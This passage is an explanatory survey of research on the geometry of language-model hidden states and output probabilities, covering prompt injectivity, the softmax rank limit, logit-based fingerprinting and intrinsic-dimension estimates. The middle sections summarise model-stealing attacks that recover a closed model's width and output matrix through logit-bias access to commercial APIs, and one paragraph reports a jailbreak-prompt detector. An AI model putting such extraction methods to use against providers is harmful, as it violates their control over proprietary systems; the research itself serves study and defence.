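Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, sketch a proof that two different prompts also almost never produce the same output distribution. This needs a separate proof because different states could still produce the same output, for instance if the final normalisation merged them. The unembedding and the softmax are analytic too, so it is again enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different output distributions. Hu et al. start from weights that separate the normalised states, then set the first row of W to the first prompt's normalised state, the second row to the second prompt's, and all other rows to zero. The highest logit is then on a different token for each prompt. The argument about training applies unchanged.

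Therefore, in exact arithmetic, even the next-token probabilities identify the whole prompt. After "jumps over the lazy", almost all the probability may go to "dog", but the tiny probabilities of the other tokens still depend on the text before that phrase. This result requires the same assumptions as the original theorem, including the one about positions.

A search may not find the original prompt even when the prompt is identifiable in principle. Hu and colleagues instructed the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a particular animal and collected 10,000 answers that contained only number sequences. They then searched for the instruction that made those answers most probable. With unlimited unfiltered data, the original instruction would be the unique best fit. Their method identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, but the instructions it found fitted the answers less well than the original,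 with an average loss of 0.437 against 0.410.

### When distinct states are too close

The theorem guarantees a gap between any two states but doesn't give its size. Von Strauss shows that if the smallest distance between any two states in a set is m, they stay distinct as long as each moves by less than m/2. Rounding every coordinate of a d-dimensional state to the nearest multiple of δ moves the state by at most δ√d/2, so it cannot make two states identical if δ is below m/√d, which is m/64 for a state of 4,096 numbers.

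Von Strauss tested when rounding causes collisions, using last-token states from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a pool of 100,000 texts. No states collided at the original 16 bits per number or after rounding to 8 bits, but 1,713 pairs collided at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Four bits allow at most 16 levels, and von Strauss spread them over a range set by the largest coordinate in the layer, so a few extreme values made the steps coarse for all the others. Nikolaou and colleagues instead rounded the weights to 4 or 8 bits and found no collisions. Rounding the weights changes the model slightly but does not round its states, so the two results are compatible.

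Even at 16 bits per number, some prompts must share a hidden state. Specifying a token takes almost 17 bits, so beyond about 3,860 tokens there are more possible prompts than vectors that a state's 65,536 bits can store, and Llama 3.1 accepts much longer prompts. Most of these prompts are gibberish, so sensible ones may still all have different states. But the theorem can't guarantee this, because it allows exceptions on any set of weights with measure zero, and the weights that can be stored at finite precision form a finite set, which has measure zero.

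Long prompts can also collide more systematically. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) constructs pairs of sequences that differ only at the end and proves that, under certain conditions, their last-token states grow arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. The paper reports such a collapse in Gemma 7B. Averaging helps explain how this can happen. If attention spreads evenly over 1,000 tokens, changing one of them affects only a thousandth of the average. Rounding can erase a difference that small, since the common 16-bit format bfloat16 stores 1.001 as 1.

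Nikolaou and colleagues saw no such shrinkage in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, where the smallest distance rose over short lengths and then levelled off. Their prompts were ordinary texts, which usually differ in many places, so this does not contradict a result about near-duplicates. Von Strauss divided the distance between states by the number of differing tokens and found that the lowest ratios fell as prompts grew longer. This is partly because the divisor grows with prompt length, since two unrelated texts of 512 tokens differ at almost every position.

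### Distinct points need not form a surface

A map that assigned each prompt a different random vector would also be injective, but its outputs would be a shapeless scatter. The theorem holds even for untrained networks and gibberish prompts, so it does not reflect any structure that a model learns from language. States can also be distinct and still have a low intrinsic dimension. Nikolaou and colleagues appended 1,000 different tokens to each of 100 prompts and measured the resulting states in GPT-2 Small, which have 768 coordinates. Their estimates of the intrinsic dimension averaged between 16 and 21, depending on the layer, while the smallest distance between states grew from 1.85 in the first layer to 4.64 in the last.

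The reachable states form a continuous set if the input vectors can vary continuously. Hu and colleagues' method begins with a soft prompt, a list of 128 vectors that replace the token embeddings of the instruction. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors while the model's weights stay fixed, so they need not match any token's embedding. The last-token state is a smooth function of these vectors, and the reachable states are the image of that function.

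This image need not be a manifold, even when only one number t varies. The smooth curve (sin t, sin 2t) is a figure eight, which crosses itself at the origin. The function t² folds the line in half, so t and −t land on the same point. The curve (t², t³) never passes through the same point twice but has a sharp tip at the origin, so an injective function can still have an image that isn't smooth. The image is a smooth surface if the inputs fill a closed and bounded region, the function is injective, and its derivative never sends a nonzero direction to zero. The theorem about prompts guarantees neither of the last two conditions, because it covers only separate points.

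When all the vectors in a soft prompt can vary freely, some different prompts must reach the same hidden state. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, a soft prompt of 128 vectors contains 524,288 numbers, and any continuous function from that many dimensions to 4,096 must send some different inputs to the same point. If the function's derivative has full rank at even one input, the set of reachable states contains a 4,096-dimensional ball, so the architecture alone need not confine the states to a thin surface. If the states of real text lie near one, the reason must involve which inputs occur in text and what the model has learned to do with them.

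## Constraints that the hidden state leaves in the output probabilities

Companies that sell access to a model usually hide its weights and hidden states, but some have let customers see token probabilities. The hidden state constrains these probabilities because it is a vector of d numbers that determines the probabilities of 100,000 tokens or more. Some constraints follow from the architecture and would appear even in a model with random weights, so only those that appear after training, and not before, are evidence of whether models learn low-dimensional structure.

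### The rank limit

Suppose we stack the final hidden states of n prompts as the rows of a matrix H. Their logits are then the rows of L = HWᵀ, which has one column per token. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its rows span, and a product of two matrices cannot have a higher rank than either of them. H has only d columns, so L has rank at most d, however many prompts we add. In Llama 3.1 8B, the logits of a billion prompts would span at most 4,096 of 128,256 dimensions. The log-probabilities span at most d + 1 dimensions, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from all the logits of a prompt, which can add only the direction in which every token's value changes equally.

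In the earlier example with four tokens, D's logit is always a weighted average of the other three. The weights add up to 1, so subtracting a constant from every logit changes both sides equally, and the relation also holds for log-probabilities:

log p(D) = 13/30 log p(A) + 10/30 log p(B) + 7/30 log p(C)

Every output of this model satisfies the equation, whatever the prompt and whatever the layers below W compute. The model cannot produce a distribution that gives 40% to D and 20% to each of the other tokens, because that distribution violates the equation. The outputs of Llama 3.1 8B satisfy about 124,000 such equations.

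Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named the limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. They considered a matrix of the true log-probabilities of a language, with a row for every context and a column for every token. If the rank of this matrix exceeds d + 1, a model with d-dimensional hidden states must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, however powerful its layers are.

### Measuring the width of closed models

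Outsiders have used the rank limit to measure d in models whose owners kept it secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) sent a model more random prompts than it could have dimensions, stacked the logits into a matrix and computed its singular values. The first d values are large and the rest come only from rounding errors, so d is the number of values before the sharp drop. They checked the method on open models, and its estimates were within about two of the true widths, which are 4,096 for Llama 7B and 8,192 for Llama 65B.

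Commercial interfaces returned log-probabilities for only a few top tokens, but they let customers add a constant to the logits of chosen tokens. A large enough constant moves any token into the top few, and its original log-probability can then be recovered with algebra. Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also recovered W for both, up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, written at the same time, estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to Carlini and colleagues' attack, and access to token probabilities has since become rare.

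The position of the drop also depends on how many dimensions the hidden states span. If the states of the random prompts had all lain in a flat subspace of 1,000 dimensions, the drop would have come at 1,000. The final hidden states of Llama 7B therefore span essentially all 4,096 dimensions. Of the six open models, only GPT-2 Small fell clearly short, at 757 of 768, which is consistent with the dozen or so directions that its W barely stretches.

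This does not rule out a low-dimensional manifold. The span includes every direction in which the states vary measurably, even slightly, and a curved surface can span many more directions than it has dimensions, as the coiled spring does. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) makes the same distinction for states recovered from logits. If a model contains a nonlinear layer with a narrow middle, the span has more dimensions than actually carry content, but the narrow middle can be detected from the intrinsic dimension.

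### The ellipsoid

The final normalisation adds a second constraint by putting every vector almost exactly on a sphere. The remaining linear steps before the logits stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid, and some models also add a shift, which moves the ellipsoid without changing its shape. All the logits that a model can produce therefore lie on the surface of one ellipsoid.

In the three-token example, suppose again that the normalisation gives every state the length √5. The logits of A and B are h₁ and h₂, so their squares always add up to 5. For the state (2, 1), this is 2² + 1² = 5. In the three-dimensional space of logits, the circle of possible states becomes an ellipse √3 times as long as it is wide. Someone who sees only the probabilities can check that the squares add up to 5, because the three logits sum to zero and so can be recovered exactly from the probabilities. The model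 can never give all three tokens equal probabilities, because all three logits would have to be zero.

The ellipsoid is a smooth manifold in the strict sense, and it exists for any weights, including the random weights a model has before training. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, it has 4,095 dimensions, or 4,094 if the normalisation also subtracts the mean. Finding a model's outputs on an ellipsoid is therefore not evidence that the model has learned a low-dimensional representation of language.

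The weights determine the ellipsoid's shape, so it differs from model to model. Finlayson and colleagues used this to identify which model produced an output. They collected log-probabilities from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss, and from the second-to-last saved version of Olmo 2. So that the rank limit alone could not identify the model, they first moved each output to the closest match in every other model's subspace, comparing only the tokens that all the models share. They then reversed the linear steps and measured how far each result lay from the sphere. The result for the model that had produced the output was always closest, by several orders of magnitude, and the test even distinguished the two versions of Olmo 2. The test works with a single set of next-token probabilities. It also works at a fixed temperature, because dividing all logits by the same number only rescales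 the ellipsoid.

The test requires the weights of the last layers. Without them, an outsider would have to fit the ellipsoid to observed outputs. Fitting an ellipse in a plane takes five points, and fitting an ellipsoid in d dimensions takes d(d + 3)/2, or 8.4 million outputs for a width of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, at September 2025 prices, collecting enough outputs would cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

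Computation time is a greater obstacle because it grows as d⁶, so doubling the width multiplies it by 64. The researchers recovered the ellipsoid of a tiny language model of width 64 and timed the fitting in up to 256 dimensions. By extrapolation, they roughly estimate that fitting the ellipsoid of a model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years on 64 processors. They suggest that a trusted third party could hold a model's ellipsoid and settle disputes about whether the model produced a harmful output. This would rely on forgery requiring too much computation to be practical, and they have not proved that no faster method exists.

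### Token rankings as signatures

The order of the tokens reveals something about W even without the probabilities, because W allows only some orders, as in the four-token example. A random matrix for seven tokens and three dimensions allows 352 of the 5,040 orders, and for a real vocabulary the share is extremely small. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) took 100 rankings of the full vocabulary from Pythia 70M, a small open model. For each ranking, they used a linear program to search for a hidden state that would produce it with another model's W. Only the model that had produced the full rankings could produce them. After one more training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of the 100.

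Partial rankings can also distinguish models. The top 370 tokens were enough to make half of the rankings impossible for a second Pythia 70M trained on similar data. A ranking from Olmo 3 8B became impossible for its instruction-tuned version at the 2,481st token.

The paper proves that finding a matrix that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. This makes the signature harder to forge than the ellipsoid, at least in the worst case. Rankings still reveal some of the model's structure. When the researchers treated them as numbers and computed singular values, the drop at d reappeared, and they recovered an approximation of the space that W's columns span, though it was far too coarse to reproduce the rankings. The attack also worked less well on real hidden states, which have a markedly different distribution, than on random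 ones drawn from a normal distribution.

### Low rank across whole continuations

The rank limit applies to one next token at a time. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for a similar pattern over longer stretches of text. Each row of their matrix represents a history (a prompt), and each column represents a future (text that could follow the prompt) paired with a token z. The entry is the logit of z after the history and the future, minus the mean logit over all tokens. If the only future is an empty text, the matrix has rank at most d, as before.

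With many futures, the output layer no longer forces a low rank. Suppose d = 1, so the logit of token z after history h and future f is a number c(h, f) times a fixed number for z. The columns for z then form a table of the values c(h, f), all multiplied by that fixed number. The output layer doesn't restrict these values, so with 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures the table could have rank 10,000, even though the vectors of next-token logits all lie on one line.

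Golowich and colleagues computed these matrices for four transformers (OLMo 1B, OLMo 7B, Llama 1B and Gemma 1B) and for Mamba 1.4B, which is not a transformer. They took up to 10,000 histories and as many futures from sources such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and code, and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future. They then replaced the matrices with approximations of rank 5 to 500. The average KL divergence between the original and approximate next-token distributions fell steadily as the rank rose. A matrix with a sixteenth of the entries gave a similar curve.

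The i-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α about 0.54 for OLMo 7B but only 0.37 for OLMo 1B before any training. The squared error of the best rank-r approximation is the sum of the squares of all singular values after the r-th. If α is above 1/2, as for OLMo 7B, that sum stays finite as the matrix grows, so a fixed rank is enough to achieve any given relative error, whereas if α is below 1/2, as for the untrained OLMo 1B, the required rank grows in proportion to the matrix's size.

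However, the measured exponent of 0.536 is only just above the threshold of 1/2. The relative error shrinks roughly as r^(−0.036), so halving it would require multiplying the rank r by over 200 million. The fitted exponent also tended to fall slightly as the matrices grew, and it might drop below 1/2 for much larger ones. The singular values alone are therefore weak evidence that the matrix is low-rank.

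A generation experiment gives more direct evidence that the rows are linearly related. The researchers approximated the row of a target prompt from Wikipedia as a weighted sum of the rows of 40,000 other histories, using 10,000 futures to fit the weights. To continue the target, they ran OLMo 1B on the other histories, summed the logits using those weights, and sampled a token from the resulting distribution. They appended this token to every history and repeated the process for 15 tokens. Across 250 continuations of 50 prompts, the distributions were closer to the model's own than those from three baselines: weights fitted to the next token only, the model limited to the last five tokens, and an earlier checkpoint of the model.

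The method still beat the baselines when the researchers shuffled the tokens among all the histories and among all the futures, turning both into nonsense. One target prompt described a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma, and a continuation built from nonsense histories mentioned broadcasts to Tulsa. The weights carried information about the target because fitting them required running the model on the target prompt followed by each future.

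If the matrix had rank exactly d, then d numbers would summarise a prompt well enough to predict the probabilities of every continuation. Golowich and colleagues prove that a simple linear system could then replace the model. It would update the d numbers by multiplying them by a matrix that depends on each new token, and compute the logits from them with another matrix. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that an algorithm can learn a model efficiently from its logits even if the matrix is only close to low rank on average.

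Unlike the rank limit and the ellipsoid, this structure comes from training. In OLMo 1B, the error of low-rank approximations dropped sharply early in training and then rose slowly. This finding concerns linear structure in a table of outputs, and does not establish that the hidden states lie on a surface of low intrinsic dimension.

### Whether the rank limit does harm

Yang and colleagues suspected that the true log-probabilities of a natural language have a far higher rank than d. For example, "north" is often followed by "Korea" in news about international politics, but rarely in a textbook on American history. They doubted that a few hundred basic patterns could be combined to produce all such dependencies. They proposed computing several softmaxes from different vectors and averaging the probabilities. The logarithm of an average is not linear, so the rank limit no longer applies. On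 a standard collection of news text, this lowered a recurrent network's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 57.3 to 54.4, with slightly fewer parameters. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the limit as partly restricting what models can express in practice.

Godey and Artzi (2026) argue in *Lost in Backpropagation* that the limit restricts expression less than it seems to. They prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision and for any vocabulary size. If all the token vectors lie on a circle and h points along one of them, that token ranks first. As the length of h grows from zero, the token's probability rises continuously from an equal share towards 1, so some length gives it any probability in between. The limit constrains only how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. They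 also cite a 2026 result by Ronen Basri and David Jacobs that extends their proof to several of the most likely tokens.

They argue that the harm occurs during training. For each prediction, the error signal at the logits has one number per token, which is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if that token came next. To adjust the layers below, training multiplies this signal by Wᵀ, which reduces it to d numbers. In the four-token example, multiplying by Wᵀ turns an average error in the proportions 13, 10, 7 and −30 for A, B, C and D into exactly zero, so this error can still change W but not the layers below.

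In models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families, the lost part of the signal was 95 to 99% as long as the whole. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the surviving part was still about 14 to 31% as long as the whole. A random 4,096-dimensional subspace of Llama 3.1's logit space would preserve about 18% of the length. Godey and Artzi conclude that W does not preferentially preserve the most informative directions, although a relatively small number of well-chosen directions could capture 50 to 70% of the signal.

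One experiment measured the effect on training by comparing eight models with about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. The model with rank 4,096 needed about a sixteenth as much text to match the final loss of the model with rank 32. But a lower rank also limits which distributions a model can express, and this result does not separate that limit from the effect on training.

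In their second experiment, the size of the final state does not limit what the model can express. Each text in an artificial language repeats a single symbol, a pattern that a transformer with two-dimensional final states could reproduce almost perfectly. A model with a width of 576 learned the pattern for small vocabularies but failed on the largest, with 131,072 symbols, at every learning rate they tried. The loss of gradient may not be the only cause, because the amount of text was the same for every vocabulary. Each symbol appeared about 40,000 times in the smallest language, which had 1,024 symbols, but only about 300 times in the largest.

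*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested the rank limit against real text. The Pythia models' training data are public, so Izzo could count how often each token follows a given string. For about 84,000 strings, Izzo fitted a separate vector of 2,560 numbers to each string's counts, along with a shared unembedding matrix. This fitted model has the same rank limit as Pythia 2.8B, but no layers that restrict the vectors. It matched the counts far better than any trained Pythia model, including the one with 12 billion parameters. The rank limit therefore explains little of the gap between the models and their data on these strings.

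As Izzo notes, the comparison is uneven because the vectors had to fit only 84,000 strings, while the Pythia models made about 300 billion predictions during training. The sample also includes many easy cases. For at least half of the strings, a single token follows more than 90% of the time, and distributions dominated by one token need few dimensions. Among strings that occur at least 10,000 times, the largest Pythia model did worst on those with many plausible continuations. A rank limit should also matter most for those strings, so it may still contribute to the errors on them.

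## Estimates of how many dimensions the hidden states occupy

Neither a model's architecture nor the rank of its outputs determines the intrinsic dimension of its hidden states, so researchers estimate it from samples of those states. Most estimates lie between 5 and 50. Researchers disagree about whether these estimates measure the dimension of a surface. The same change to the text can raise or lower an estimate, depending on which states are sampled.

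### From neighbour distances to a dimension

The best-known estimator, TwoNN, which Elena Facco and colleagues published in 2017, uses only two distances per point. Suppose points lie evenly scattered over a surface of unknown dimension d. The number of points within a distance r of any one of them grows as rᵈ, since doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4 and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂, so the chance that r₁ is less than a fraction u of r₂ is uᵈ. It follows that the natural logarithm of r₂/r₁ averages 1/d, which gives the estimate:

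d ≈ 1 / mean of log(r₂/r₁)

The dimension can be estimated by dividing each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest, averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios over all points, and taking the reciprocal. A mean of 0.05 gives an estimate of 20. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In 20 dimensions it is typically only 3.5% farther, and in 4,096 dimensions less than 0.02%, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. Doubling every distance doesn't change the estimate, which depends only on the ratios.

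The method assumes the points are about equally dense within each small neighbourhood, and its estimate depends on the size of that neighbourhood. For example, a crumpled sheet of paper is three-dimensional at distances below its thickness, two-dimensional at a few millimetres, and three-dimensional again at the scale of the whole ball. Many studies of language models therefore use a later method, Gride, which can compare the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th. Cheng and colleagues tried a range of neighbours and chose one where the estimate was roughly stable.

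Effective rank is computed from the singular values of the matrix of all the states, without using neighbours. Dividing each singular value by their total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ p log p). If n directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the effective rank is n. A related measure, the participation ratio, is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the same directions.

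A curve that winds through many directions separates the two kinds of measure. As t runs from 0 to 2π, the point

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t)

traces a closed loop in 100 dimensions. One number fixes the position on the loop, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. But all 100 coordinates have the same variance and none correlates with another, so the effective rank and the participation ratio are both 100. If we place 10,000 random points on the loop, they lie about 0.13 apart along it, while points on unrelated stretches are about 10 apart. Each point's nearest neighbours are then almost always on the same stretch, and TwoNN returns about 1. With only 20 points, many of the nearest neighbours would lie on other stretches, and the estimate would be well above 1.

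### A peak in the middle layers

Cheng and colleagues applied Gride to the last-token hidden states of five models (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), each with 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional hidden states. They split the 20-token sequences from each corpus into groups of 10,000 and estimated the dimension of each group separately. The estimates were in the tens, around a hundredth of the ambient dimension. In four of the models, the estimate rose steeply from around layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT, the peak came later, between about layers 17 and 23. All five models also had a second peak near the end, which matched the first only in OLMo. Results for Pythia and OPT were very similar with 128-token sequences.

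The peak was absent in untrained models and much weaker for shuffled text. Across versions of Pythia released from different stages of training, the estimated dimension rose at every layer and the peak became more pronounced. The estimate was even lower before training, so training did not produce the low dimension, and an estimate in the tens is not by itself evidence that a model has compressed language onto a low-dimensional surface.

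Texts whose hidden states are nearest neighbours in the layers at the peak are often far apart in the first layer. Small classifiers trained on the hidden states recovered a text's grammar and meaning poorly before the peak and fairly well from about the peak onwards. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the layers at the peak are the first to build an abstract description of the whole input.

### Dimension and uncertainty within a prompt

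Viswanathan and colleagues estimated around 10 dimensions for prompt clouds, compared with around 40 for last-token clouds. The estimates again peaked in the early to middle layers. Sample size may explain part of the gap, because smaller samples usually give lower estimates when the dimension is high. Viswanathan and colleagues used clouds of 1,024 points, while Cheng and colleagues used 10,000.

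Across the 2,244 prompts, those with a higher estimated dimension tended to have higher surprisal, which is the average of −log p over the tokens that came next. This held in all four models tested, from the early layers on, and for two other estimators. Viswanathan and colleagues explain this correlation by the output layer. The unembedding is linear, so it should roughly preserve dimension. In Llama 3 8B, the logarithms of the estimates for the final states and for their logits had a correlation of 0.98. The estimate for the logits had a correlation of 0.6 with the average entropy of the output distributions, a measure of how evenly they spread probability, and average entropy nearly equalled average surprisal.

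To explain the middle step, Viswanathan and colleagues considered a model whose outputs are equally likely to be any distribution over n tokens. The average entropy is then 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is 1.9 for 10 tokens and 4.2 for 100. Entropy has to rise with dimension in this toy case because adding dimensions means adding plausible tokens, but real states need not behave this way. In the earlier three-token example, states on a short line through the origin are one-dimensional but give all three tokens nearly equal probability, so their entropy is close to the maximum. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof for realistic logits, and the correlation is evidence about the texts and models they tested.

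A simple classifier used the dimension estimates from all layers of Llama 3 8B to detect malicious prompts. On prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens from three collections, it was right 90 to 94% of the time, while two language models trained as safety filters scored between 52 and 80%. The classifier did worse on short prompts. In one collection of jailbreak attempts, its accuracy was 92% for long prompts but only 59 to 68% for those of 100 to 500 tokens. In another collection, the harmless examples came from a separate, general body of text, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the source.

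### Why shuffling has opposite effects

Shuffling words lowers the estimated dimension of last-token clouds and raises that of prompt clouds, as described in the first section. Sample size cannot explain these opposite effects, because each group compared clouds with equal numbers of points.

The difference makes sense because each point in a last-token cloud summarises a different text. Coherent texts differ in subject, grammar, tone and likely continuation, and a trained model's middle layers extract many of these properties. A shuffled text contains little to extract beyond which words occurred, so the summaries vary in fewer ways.

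In a prompt cloud, shuffling instead breaks up the correlations between states of the same text, so they spread in more independent directions. Shuffling also makes each next token harder to predict, which fits the link between dimension and surprisal. Viswanathan and colleagues tested this by shuffling blocks of a prompt, reducing the block size in stages from 256 tokens to one. The peak grew as the blocks got smaller.

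Comparisons of direction also fit this account. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) measured the cosine similarity between last-token states of different prompts. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average was about 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and about 0.8 in Pythia 6.9B, and it changed little from layer to layer. By contrast, Viswanathan and colleagues found that the similarity between states of the same prompt rises with depth in Llama.

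### Multiple-choice questions and arithmetic

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, asked whether the dimension of the hidden states changes when a model arrives at an answer. They gave 28 models multiple-choice questions and collected the states at the last position. They also applied the unembedding matrix at every layer to see where the right option began to rank first. Most estimates of the dimension were between 5 and 37, although each state consisted of 768 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model.

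The estimated dimension peaked most clearly in the vectors that the feedforward blocks add to the residual stream, and changed more smoothly in the hidden states. On COPA, a test of causal reasoning, the estimate for the feedforward outputs peaked sharply, and accuracy rose as the estimate fell. The curve was flatter on science questions from the exam collection MMLU. Joshi and colleagues read the fall as compression just before the model selects an answer, but call the evidence correlational. All the prompts in such a test share a template and end in one of a few letters, so the states that predict those letters might converge whether or not compression helps the model select an answer.

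On simple sums, by contrast, the larger Pythia models' accuracy began to rise just after the estimate reached a low point rather than a peak. This makes it hard to treat a peak as a general sign of a decision. The final estimate also did not reliably predict a model's accuracy. The two had a weak negative correlation, but it disappeared once Joshi and colleagues excluded models that did no better than the baseline.

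Within each operation, the arithmetic questions differ only in two whole numbers, one from 0 to 99 and the other from 1 to 50. If the hidden state changed smoothly with both numbers, the hidden states would lie on a two-dimensional sheet. Joshi and colleagues report estimates in their usual range of 5 to 37 dimensions for such template tasks too. The estimates may exceed two because the sheet winds so much between one whole number and the next that a state's nearest neighbours lie on other parts of it, as happens on the 100-dimensional loop with too few points.

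### When local dimension and effective rank diverge

Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, reported that the local dimension can fall with depth while the effective rank rises. They tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on short sentences about topics such as saving money or repairing software, each with a phrase like "this afternoon" or "in five years" added. The TwoNN estimate of local dimension fell with depth in five of the models. For short-term sentences in Pythia 12B, it averaged 15.1 in the first third of the layers and 9.9 in the last third. In Qwen3-14B, another of the five, it fell only from 11.7 to 11.2.

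The two trends are compatible because a layer can squeeze each neighbourhood into fewer dimensions while bending the cloud as a whole into new directions. Gupta and Shenk's results also depend heavily on the choice of global measure. While the effective rank rose, the participation ratio in most of the models fell to a minimum close to 1 in the middle layers and then rose again.

Even these two global measures can disagree widely about the same set of states. Suppose one direction has a singular value of 100 and 99 others have a singular value of 1. The participation ratio is only 1.02 because it squares the singular values, which gives the largest one far more weight. The effective rank does not square them and is about 20. The mean state can produce such a dominant direction if researchers do not subtract it first.

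These prompts were much narrower than the texts that Cheng and colleagues sampled, so the absence of a common mid-layer peak does not contradict the earlier result. The design of the prompts strongly affected some of the estimates. In one set, the sentences without any hint of a time span were stubs such as "The individual is", and only 711 of the 7,064 were distinct. The Qwen models' states for these stubs had an estimated dimension of about 2, compared with 12 to 14 for the completed sentences. The low estimate is probably due to the repeated stubs as much as to the models.

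### Errors from small samples

Nearest-neighbour methods need neighbours that are close, but in high dimensions even the nearest point is usually far away. If 5,000 points fill a disc, the nearest neighbour of its centre is typically at about 1.4% of the radius. If they fill a 50-dimensional ball, it is at about 84% of the radius, so the neighbourhood is almost as wide as the ball itself. Bringing the nearest neighbour to within a tenth of the radius would take about 10⁵⁰ points.

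Schulte and Rügamer measured the resulting error by drawing 5,000 points from balls of known dimension. TwoNN and a related method that uses 20 neighbours both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew sharply as the true dimension rose. When they fixed the true dimension at 50 and changed only the number of coordinates (the ambient dimension), the estimates stayed almost the same.

Small samples bias the participation ratio too. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate formula for the error. For a language model, where researchers can record every coordinate of the state, it reduces to

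1/estimate ≈ 1/number of texts + 1/true value

If the true participation ratio is 100, the usual calculation gives about 83 from a sample of 483 texts and about 32 from a sample of 48. These estimates are low mainly because the denominator, which averages the squared similarity between pairs of states, includes each state paired with itself. Such pairs always have a high similarity, and they make up a larger share of the pairs in a small sample. The correction leaves out every term that uses the same text twice, and it can also leave out terms that use the same coordinate twice.

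Chun and colleagues tested the sample-size correction on Llama 3's last-token states for 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected values were much too low, but both the corrected and uncorrected values rose towards the middle layers and then fell. The mid-layer peak in this measure is therefore not just an effect of sample size.

The correction does not fix TwoNN, but Chun and colleagues offer a local version of their own measure, which uses only points inside a small ball. In a simulation with random noise, this version recovered the true dimension, while TwoNN gave far too high an estimate because noise spreads points in every direction at short distances. Nearest-neighbour estimates are therefore lower bounds, as researchers often describe them, only if noise is small. Chun and colleagues tested the local version on simulated data and recordings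 from a macaque's visual cortex, not on a language model. Its noise correction compares two recordings of the same inputs, so it would change little in a language model, which gives nearly identical states each time it receives the same input.

### Can a layer raise the dimension?

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true dimension never rises from one layer to the next, so the peaks in the estimates cannot reflect a rise in the true dimension, as they would if the bias were consistent. Their proof uses the fact that most parts of a network are Lipschitz functions. A function is Lipschitz if it never stretches the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor L.

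In a d-dimensional cloud, the share of points within a distance r of a given point shrinks like rᵈ as r approaches zero. A Lipschitz layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor L, so the ball of radius Lr around the point's new position contains at least the same share. Because L does not change the exponent, the new dimension is at most d. A layer that is continuous but not Lipschitz could raise the dimension, as a curve that fills a square does. The bound also holds for data on several separate manifolds. Since the reported estimates rise in the early layers, Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension even in relative terms.

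The argument applies to image networks in which each layer's output is a function of the previous layer's output. Dimension estimates from the same estimators rise in those networks too, which supports the warning against treating a rise in the estimate as a rise in the true dimension.

The argument has a gap for last-token clouds. Schulte and Rügamer say that attention is Lipschitz as long as its inputs stay within a bounded region. But the theorem also requires each cloud to be a function of the one before, and a last-token cloud is not, because attention computes the new state at the last position from the old states at all positions. Schulte and Rügamer mention this dependence when they explain why researchers choose the last token, but they still apply the theorem to last-token clouds.

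A two-token prompt shows how the dimension of the last-token cloud can rise without violating the theorem. Suppose the last token's vector is always the same, while the first token's vector can be anywhere on a circle. The last-token cloud is then a single point, with dimension 0. If attention adds half of the first vector to the last one, the last-token cloud becomes a circle, with dimension 1. The theorem still holds for the two vectors taken together, which trace a one-dimensional loop both before and after attention. In real prompts, the last position also gathers information previously stored at other positions, so the dimension of its cloud can rise in the same way.

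The hidden states of a single prompt come closer to meeting the theorem's condition. If every token could attend to the whole prompt and attention ignored position, one function would map all of the prompt's states to the next layer. But in the models studied here, each token attends to a different stretch of text, so the function changes with position.

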